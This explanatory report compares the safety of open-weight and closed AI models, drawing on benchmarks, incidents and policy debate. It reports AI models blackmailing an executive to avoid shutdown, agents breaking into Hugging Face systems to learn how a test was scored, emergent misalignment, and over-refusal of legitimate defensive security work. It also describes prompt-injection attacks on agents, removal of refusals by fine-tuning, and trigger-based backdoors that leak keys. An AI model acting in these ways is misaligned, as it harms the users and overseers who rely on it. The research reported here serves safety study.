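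The other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous. Some may be too weak to help an attacker much, and a developer may run tests without publishing them. The review also judges developers by practices that its own authors proposed, and one of them, Casper, co-wrote both "Deep Ignorance" and the 2026 review of open problems. Even so, outsiders have little evidence about whether most of these developers measured the risks before publishing the weights.

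### How release decisions distort comparisons

When developers measure the risks and hold back the most dangerous models, the published models look safer than the closed ones. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Suppose ten models score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on a test of weapons knowledge, and developers publish only those that score below 60. The published models would average 30 and the closed ones 80.

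OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2025 show how comparing open and hosted models can mislead. In July, the company launched ChatGPT Agent as a hosted product and treated it as High risk in biology. In August, it published gpt-oss after finding that even an altered version was below that level. Someone who compared the two could easily conclude that openness makes OpenAI's models less dangerous, but gpt-oss's lower risk was part of the reason OpenAI published it.

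Developers can also keep their most capable models closed for commercial reasons. Arab48 reports that Meta still offers its most powerful models, called Muse Wonder, only as a hosted service. The company may consider them too risky to publish, but it also has an obvious reason to sell access to its best products. Keeping the models closed doesn't by itself show which motive mattered.

Closed models may look more dangerous than open ones on tests of weapons knowledge but safer on tests of refusals. The most capable models are often closed, and developers have reason to give them the strongest safeguards. These models could therefore know more about weapons and also refuse more often.

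Developers that don't measure the risks also can't select strongly for safety. Their open-weight models may contain as much knowledge about weapons as closed models of similar ability, as one open model in Meta's comparison apparently did. Averaging these models with carefully screened ones such as gpt-oss would misrepresent both groups.

Developers could best remedy this by publishing test results for the models they decided to keep closed. Researchers could then compare models just above and just below a company's risk limit, which would be about equally risky but differ in whether their weights were published. Few companies have tested enough models for this, and the comparison would be much less reliable if a company changed its limit between releases.

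## Refusals and misbehaviour in models as shipped

As shipped, closed models usually refuse more harmful requests than open-weight models do. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to nearly 100, depending on the test. Part of the gap comes from which models the researchers chose. In a hosted service, nearly all the refusals can come from the host's filters.

### Harmful instructions to a hospital robot

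*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each prompt contained a description of the room, a list of 11 things the robot could do, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medication. The model could refuse or return a plan of action. GPT-5.4 judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

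The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. These are the averages for the main model families:

| Family | Weights | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Closed | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Closed | 28.0% |
| GPT | Closed | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Open | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Open | 64.4% |
| Llama | Open | 80.7% |

The open group is weighted heavily towards one family, with 17 Llama models, all with rates above 60%. Some of these appear to be medical versions that other organisations made from Meta's models, rather than models as Meta shipped them. The 14 medical models in the study did about as well as the general models they were paired with, so their main effect was probably to count the Llama family several times.

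Age and size also matter. Newer models had lower violation rates in both groups, and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, had a rate of 93.3%. For the open models, Nakao and Takemoto estimated the two effects together:

violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date

The equation uses size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date, both in standard deviations from the average open model. An open model one standard deviation larger and newer than average has a predicted rate of 45.7%. At two standard deviations the prediction is 22.2%, about the same as the median closed model's rate. Size and date could therefore explain much of the gap, but the equation can't show how much because it leaves out the closed models, whose sizes are mostly secret.

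Differences between developers can't explain the whole gap either, because Google's open Gemma models averaged 36 points more than its closed Gemini models. But the Gemma group includes a model with only 1 billion parameters. Nakao and Takemoto also ran the open models themselves and used the closed ones through their developers' services, so any filters on those services would make the closed models look better.

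Among the open models, family made almost no difference once the equation accounted for size and date, though it covered only four families. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 older open-weight models on written prompts and found instead that models in the same family behaved much the same across generations and sizes. Llama was one of the more cautious families, and Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% of the harmful prompts in one test.

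Llama was therefore among the safest families in conversation and the least safe at controlling a robot. One possible reason is that developers train models to refuse mainly in conversation, so the models may refuse less reliably when they have to return a structured command. A single benchmark is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a different kind of product.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. Their rates of unsafe answers to plainly worded harmful requests varied much more between developers than between open and closed models.

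### OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5.2

Comparing two models from one developer in the same agent software removes some of the confounding. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with its closed GPT-5.2 in this way. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, and attacked the agents directly and indirectly. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent do something harmful. In an indirect attack, the user's request is innocent, but someone else has planted a malicious instruction where the agent will find it, for example in an email.

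An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the harmful task, which a program checked by inspecting the simulated service afterwards. These are the results for all 14 areas of work and for two areas in which the models were about equally competent:

| Area | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
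| All | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Telecoms | gpt-oss-120b | 65.0% | 53.1% | 56.0% |
| Telecoms | GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
| Windows | gpt-oss-120b | 67.9% | 14.7% | 33.3% |
| Windows | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 13.0% | 44.6% |

Much of the open model's apparent overall safety advantage comes from its failure to complete tasks of any kind. In customer relationship management, it completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks, so it was unlikely to complete many harmful ones. In telecoms and Windows, where it was almost as capable as GPT-5.2, indirect attacks succeeded against it slightly more often and direct attacks less often, so neither model was consistently safer.

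The attacks may also have made gpt-oss look more resistant than it is. Chen and colleagues developed them against GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5.2, and then used them unchanged on every model. Attacks tuned to gpt-oss might have succeeded more often.

The software around the model affected the success rate of direct attacks more than the choice between these two models did. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent software to OpenClaw, a different agent program, the attacks' success rate fell by 20 points, from 58.8% to 38.6%. The difference between GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss was 12 points. GPT-5.2 completed almost as many ordinary tasks in OpenClaw as before, so the drop wasn't due to a loss of competence.

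### DeepSeek and American models

Chen and colleagues also ran the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw. Direct attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against it, 28.9% against the closed GPT-5.5 and 38.6% against GPT-5.2. The three models completed between 78% and 87% of ordinary tasks, so competence can't explain much of this gap. The gap is therefore better evidence of a real difference in safety than the comparison with gpt-oss. But the models come from different companies, and DeepSeek may simply do less safety training than OpenAI.

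CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had reported an even wider gap for earlier DeepSeek models in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When its testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

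All the DeepSeek models in that evaluation had open weights, but so did one of the American models, gpt-oss. CAISI compared the models by country rather than by release policy. Its results suggest that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than their American rivals, but don't show that publishing the weights was the cause. DeepSeek has since replaced these models.

### Requests for help with software flaws

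Open and closed models differ most in cybersecurity. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models three separate tasks for each of 430 software flaws. The first was to find and explain the flaw in the code. The second was to write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as an input that crashes the program. The third was to write an exploit, which uses the flaw to, for example, steal data or take control of a server.

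A proof of concept can help defenders as well as attackers. Three security experts therefore rated each requested proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. They rated 157 as lower-risk (1 or 2) and 273 as higher-risk (3 or 4). The line between the two groups is somewhat uncertain, since pairs of experts disagreed about which group a request belonged to about 18% of the time.

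| Closed models | Lower-risk requests refused | Higher-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |

The three open-weight models were each given 1,290 tasks, including the 430 exploits, and refused almost none of them. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and GLM-5.3 refused none.

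Saebo and colleagues ran each task only once. They ran the closed models in their developers' own agent programs, Claude Code and Codex, and the open ones in a general-purpose program through outside hosts. The different software could have affected how well the models did the tasks, but it's unlikely to explain a gap between refusing everything and refusing almost nothing.

Closed weights didn't guarantee refusal. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol refused all 157 lower-risk requests, while GPT-5.6 Terra refused six. Both are closed OpenAI models of the same generation, so the company evidently applied different rules to them.

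None of the closed models distinguished well between the two levels of risk. Five refused every proof of concept, Terra accepted most, and Opus 4.8 refused the less dangerous requests more often than the more dangerous ones.

### The cost of unnecessary refusals

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. But unnecessary refusals cause harm, especially to people defending computer systems. Saebo and colleagues describe how Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to investigate an attack on its systems in July 2026. The models refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models it hosted itself.

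The same problem appeared in the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, a routine part of checking software. GPT-6 Astra refused only five, so a service can block exploits without blocking most of this work. Saebo and colleagues also checked whether the models completed a subset of the tasks correctly. The open-weight models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe tasks and 59% to 64% of the risky ones, which makes them about equally useful to defenders and attackers.

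Nakao and Takemoto checked for unnecessary refusals by rewriting each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one. On average, models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Some of the models with low violation rates refused far more, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5%). Across all 72 models, refusing harmless instructions had no clear relationship with refusing harmful ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer versions tended to refuse harmless instructions more often, though the study included only seven models from each family.

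Open-weight models vary just as widely. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts, and that these rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused the most harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested more recent open-weight models in up to 60 languages. They took harmful prompts and swapped the dangerous words for harmless ones, so that each pair of prompts had nearly the same wording. These are the average results on two sets of translated prompts:

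| Open-weight model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4% and 0.5% | 31.8% and 45.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% and 0.3% | 3.5% and 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2% and 3.2% | 3.2% and 7.5% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss was very safe but often unhelpful. Google's model was more helpful and somewhat less safe, and Qwen was as safe as gpt-oss with far fewer unnecessary refusals. The figures for unnecessary refusals are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a prompt was harmless. That problem affects all three models, so it's unlikely to explain the differences between them.

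The language of a test can also change the result. Ai2's fully open Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English prompts in the first set, which would put it level with gpt-oss, but it gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts.

### Refusals by the model and refusals by the host

If a host's filter stops a share *f* of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share *r* of those that get through, then:

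total refusals = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

If the filter stops 90% of requests and the model refuses half of the rest, the service refuses 95%. But an outsider can't tell from this how the model would behave without the filter, because it might refuse all of the requests the filter stopped, or none of them. With a closed model, usually only the host can find out, by switching the filter off.

Saebo and colleagues left the filters on but recorded which refusals came from the hosting service. They told each model to write a special marker if it declined a task for safety reasons, and counted messages from the service separately. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the service and 28 from the models themselves.

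The seven closed models faced 9,030 tasks altogether. The services let 3,444 of them run, and the models refused 0.8% of those. The models might have refused a larger share of the full set, because the filters had already stopped most of the dangerous tasks, and most of the remaining ones only involved explaining a flaw.

The timing of the refusals provides better evidence. In 863 of 865 cases, OpenAI's service stopped GPT-6 Astra before it had done any work, so nobody can tell what the model would have done. All of Claude Opus 4.8's recorded refusals came from the filter, which stopped the model after it had processed an average of about 247,000 tokens. In eight cases the model had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit, so in those cases at least, the filter stopped something the model hadn't refused to do.

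When the filter for Claude Opus 5.5 detected a cybersecurity request, the service passed it to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues counted this as a refusal and ended the task. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals happened this way, so a real customer might still have got help from the older model.

All ten refusals recorded for the open-weight MiMo also came from the company hosting it, not the model. Someone who ran MiMo on their own computer might therefore see no refusals on these tasks.

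A host can also add standing instructions to make a model more cautious. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. For models with weak safety training, a reminder seems to be a poor substitute for a filter or better training.

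In cybersecurity, then, the host produces nearly all the refusals that users of these closed services see. How much most of these models would refuse on their own is unknown. The host's share could be very different for other subjects, such as biological weapons or self-harm, where a developer may rely more on training the model to refuse.

### Behaviour that refusal tests miss

Chen and colleagues often saw agents built on GPT and Gemini models carry out a harmful action and then refuse the request. They suspect the cause is software that lets a model issue several actions at once, before it has processed the results of the first. A test based only on the final answer would count these cases as safe.

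Agents that pass a refusal test can also fail under attack. When Chen and colleagues stated harmful goals openly, almost all the agents refused, but the same agents carried out many of those goals when the researchers disguised them or planted them in tools and messages. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, was the most vulnerable to indirect attacks, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. They succeeded 41.7% of the time against the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two models ran in different software.

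Other tests look for harmful behaviour that nobody requested. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user, then asked the models questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers such as praise for dictators or calls for AI to enslave humans about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed the change.

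The same training had a similar but weaker effect on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and almost none on the closed GPT-4o mini. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a class, which suggests that the deception mattered more than the code. Betley and colleagues altered GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent the problem.

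*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) tested 16 unaltered models from several developers, including Anthropic, which published the study. In one scenario, a model managing email for a fictional company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

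Some closed and some open-weight models also had low blackmail rates. When the researchers adapted the scenario for particular models, OpenAI's closed o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in 12%. Release status was therefore a poor predictor of blackmail. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the rates don't show how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, and all the models tested are now old.

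In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had told them to. METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This resembles reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score by means the task's designers didn't intend.

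The agents in that incident ran on closed models, but this is weak evidence that closed models are more prone to such behaviour. OpenAI was running a very large number of capable agents and kept records that investigators could examine. If an open-weight model did something similar on a private computer, there might be no records, or nobody with a reason to publish them.

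## What changes once the weights are public

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how other people alter or use their copies. This makes misuse harder to stop, but also helps researchers and lets users keep a model after its developer retires it.

### Removing refusals

Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, training on a few dozen examples can undo current safeguards in minutes. In a worst-case test of its own model gpt-oss, OpenAI removed nearly all of the model's refusals.

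People who want a model without refusals can also download one that someone else has altered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models with their refusals removed. Many are probably versions of the same few popular models, but altered copies are still easy to find.

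Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to give harmful answers. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions therefore needs to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new information about weapons or hacking. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model's original training limits how much fine-tuning can add to its abilities. The danger of an altered copy therefore depends largely on what the model had already learned, which is why some developers filter their pretraining data.

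The clearest evidence of real harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but their existence doesn't show how often people use them or how much harm they have caused.

Closed models share part of this risk when their hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit of companies and civil society groups, acknowledged that customers can sometimes use fine-tuning to get past a closed model's safety measures. Betley and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's service to alter GPT-4o. The host can inspect the training examples, monitor the altered model and shut it down, but these checks aren't reliable either. Casper and colleagues describe it as an open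 problem to detect customers who disguise harmful training data.

### Safeguards that resist alteration

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model, and to adjust the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. However, a real attacker may use a different method, and Casper and colleagues note that each defence of this kind was trained against only a narrow range of attacks.

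Researchers who design a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each step can use many examples. At 16 examples per step, for instance, 500 steps would use 8,000. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

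Even a defence that withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in "Deep Ignorance" took hours but were still cheap. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, the realistic aim is to make removing it too much trouble. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear that anyone can achieve even this.

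Their review appeared in March 2026. Zingg and colleagues reached a similar view in October, describing safety fine-tuning and unlearning (training a model to forget particular knowledge) as unreliable, and data filtering as one of the few safeguards that remain robust after the weights are public.

Developers have disclosed little about their efforts to make open-weight models safe. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular open-weight language models released in 2025 by ten organisations. Six of the ten mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do by altering its model, and none mentioned training a model to resist alteration. Some may have done this work without reporting it.

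### Who can see how a model is used

A host can investigate suspicious use because every request passes through its computers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on misuse of Claude that it had disrupted since the previous December. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in the report of biological research that could support weapons development. The users had bypassed regional access controls and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards.

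These cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* says the company had difficulty telling legitimate research from weapons work, because developing a new vaccine can look much like developing a weapon. Anthropic chose to be overly cautious, so it may have banned some legitimate scientists. Nobody outside the company can easily check its judgement, and the report can't show how many cases the company missed.

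Other cases in the report show how users avoid detection. One Iranian group used Claude to build spyware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small tasks across separate sessions.

If a biologist put the same questions to a local copy of an open-weight model, the model's developer would have no way to notice and no account to ban. The lack of published cases involving local models is therefore very weak evidence that people aren't misusing them. The same privacy also protects ordinary users, such as a hospital that doesn't want to send patients' records to another company.

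One of Anthropic's cases involved both kinds of model. A consultant used Claude to design and program a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The system ran on the service's own computers, using local language models that Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic banned the consultant's account. This stopped him from using Claude to develop the system further but didn't affect the version already in use.

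### Correcting a fault or withdrawing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched its users back to the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

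The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer can still slow the spread of a faulty open-weight model by no longer offering it, and can make it obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. But neither step affects copies that people already have.

Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code. Zingg and colleagues argue that the only sure way to remove a fault from a model is to retrain it from scratch, because other methods can hide the fault without removing it. Closed models have the same problem, but the company hosting one can add a filter or restore an older version while it works on a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only offer users an update, which may not work on copies they have fine-tuned.

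Some users also have a reason to refuse the update. People who run ordinary software are usually the ones at risk from its security flaws, so they have a good reason to install the fix. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon would prefer the faulty model, and the victims would be other people. Zingg and colleagues conclude that honest users who update their copies don't reduce this danger.

Developers therefore have their best chance to correct a model before they publish its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend first giving a small group access and watching for problems, as Z.ai did when it let selected security partners test GLM-5.3.

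### Altered and repackaged copies

Users may also unknowingly download a copy that someone has altered. In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on this and other risks for organisations that run open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises the guidance and describes two recent experiments with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

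The security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. When someone used the altered model in OpenAI's coding program and the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's passwords and keys. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. Extensive testing could miss either backdoor if the tests never included the trigger.

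Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to check where a model came from before they test how it behaves. The developer signs the published file cryptographically, so the user's software can detect any later change to it. The companies explain that behavioural testing can't replace this check, because it never "establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

A valid signature shows that a file is the one the developer published, but not that the developer's version is safe. It also doesn't cover the many legitimate derivatives, because fine-tuning a model produces a new file. Researchers are working on ways to trace a derivative back to its original, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Some developers add hidden marks to identify their models, but common changes such as compression and further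 fine-tuning can erase them.

A model file can be dangerous even if the model isn't. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, and opening a Pickle file can run any program hidden in it. Researchers at F5 Labs warn that download sites' scans don't guarantee a file is safe.

Much of the guidance describes work that a host would otherwise do. It advises organisations to add their own filters, limit access, keep people involved in oversight, and watch for newly reported flaws. A large bank can probably manage this, but a small company that chose an open-weight model to save money may not be able to.

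### Research that needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined what researchers do with open-weight models that they can't do with closed ones. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and for each family reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They found 258 papers that needed the weights, although this total appears to count some papers more than once, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models.

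| Use in research | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Continuing a model's pretraining, compressing it, combining it with others, testing it on different hardware, modifying it in other ways | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model, examining its internal workings | Mostly, because hosted services offer only limited versions |
| Sending prompts and studying the answers | No |

The researchers who used closed models did little except send prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that open weights allow a wider range of research. Their evidence supports this well, but it doesn't show how valuable the extra research was. The papers date from 2019 to 2024. Companies could let researchers do more through their services, though Miller and colleagues note that companies have commercial reasons not to.

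Research on open-weight models can also make closed ones safer. Zingg and colleagues credit this research with much of what is known about language model security, including methods that developers later applied to closed models. Attackers also benefit, because a prompt designed using one model's weights sometimes works on other models, including closed ones.

### Independence from a provider

People who have the weights and suitable hardware can keep using a model whatever happens to its developer. Everyone else risks losing access. Zingg and colleagues cite a recent example, the US government's temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Competition between hosts can also lower the price of using an open-weight model. But users still depend partly on developers, because a downloaded model gradually falls behind newer ones and most users can't train a replacement.

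Hugging Face also benefited from this independence when it investigated the July 2026 attack, because it could turn to open-weight models after closed ones refused to help. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified the company's analysis as an attempted attack. Hosts can reduce this problem by giving approved security teams access to less restricted models, as Anthropic does with Mythos. A company that wasn't approved before an attack would still have to wait for access.

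### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The same month, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the campaign followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers.

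The letter argues that open weights let schools, hospitals and small businesses use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control published weights and altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It adds that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and shared datasets.

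Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely".

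The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) lists the policies Amodei supports instead of a ban: export controls on chips, action against unauthorised distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He believes the testing would have to include China to work. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that he opposes a US ban on using Chinese models, because it would mostly affect legitimate businesses.

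Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones, while many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open-weight models.

Neither side wants a general ban, so their positions are closer than the argument suggests. But mandatory testing could have an effect similar to a ban on the most capable open-weight models. Suppose a test covers what an attacker could do by altering a model, and no safeguard reliably survives alteration. A model with dangerous knowledge would then fail if its weights were to be released, even if it could pass when offered only as a hosted service. The signatories could reasonably see such a rule as one of the restrictions they oppose.

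Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, a company can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. The Hugging Face case supports the letter's argument about this kind of defence. Biology is different because a person who learns how to make a pathogen may need to succeed only once, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The letter's argument about defence covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't address this concern.

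### What outsiders can verify

The letter also compares open-weight models to open-source software, whose users can inspect the code. Zingg and colleagues think this comparison is misleading. A user can rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that the result matches the published program exactly. Retraining a language model can't provide the same check, because it gives different weights even from the same data. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a cleaned corpus alongside weights trained on other data.

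A published corpus could also contain a backdoor that nobody finds. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which a few poisoned documents were enough to create one, and attackers can disguise those documents among billions of others. Examining the weights may not reveal the backdoor, because existing detection methods work in some cases but often fail, and theorists have shown that some backdoors would be undetectable even to someone with full access to a model. If a user did find poisoned text, it would be hard to prove who was responsible, because the developer could have collected it from the web without noticing.

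Outsiders can still check a model in more ways when more of it is public, and Zingg and colleagues describe several. With the weights, users can be sure that the model they tested is the one they are running. They can also do a white-box audit, which examines the model's weights and internal calculations as well as its answers. With the training data, they can search for test questions, which would make the model's scores misleading.

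Auditors can also repeat part of the training if the developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They could start from one checkpoint, train on the data that the developer says came next, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoints divide the training into 100 stages and an auditor can repeat only five, chosen at random. If the developer lied about the data in half of the stages, the auditor would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one false stage. If it lied about only one stage, the chance would be 5%. Partial retraining is therefore much better at exposing a largely false account of the training data than at detecting a few poisoned documents. Even when the auditor picks the right stage, a handful of documents may change the weights less than the normal variation between training runs.

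Attested training could provide a stronger check. The developer trains the model on secure hardware, which produces a signed record linking the code, the data and the final weights. Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning. It would also be of little use to the public for closed models, because outsiders need the weights and data to compare with the record.

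Zingg and colleagues ask whether openness protects users from a developer that is trying to deceive them, which is a demanding standard. But many problems with training data are honest mistakes, such as private details or test questions that a developer failed to remove. Publishing the corpus lets other people find these mistakes, even though it can't prove how the weights were made.

A developer can also keep a model closed and show its weights and data privately to a government auditor. The auditor would find it as hard as the public would to confirm that the model was trained on that data, and could approve a corpus that the developer never used.
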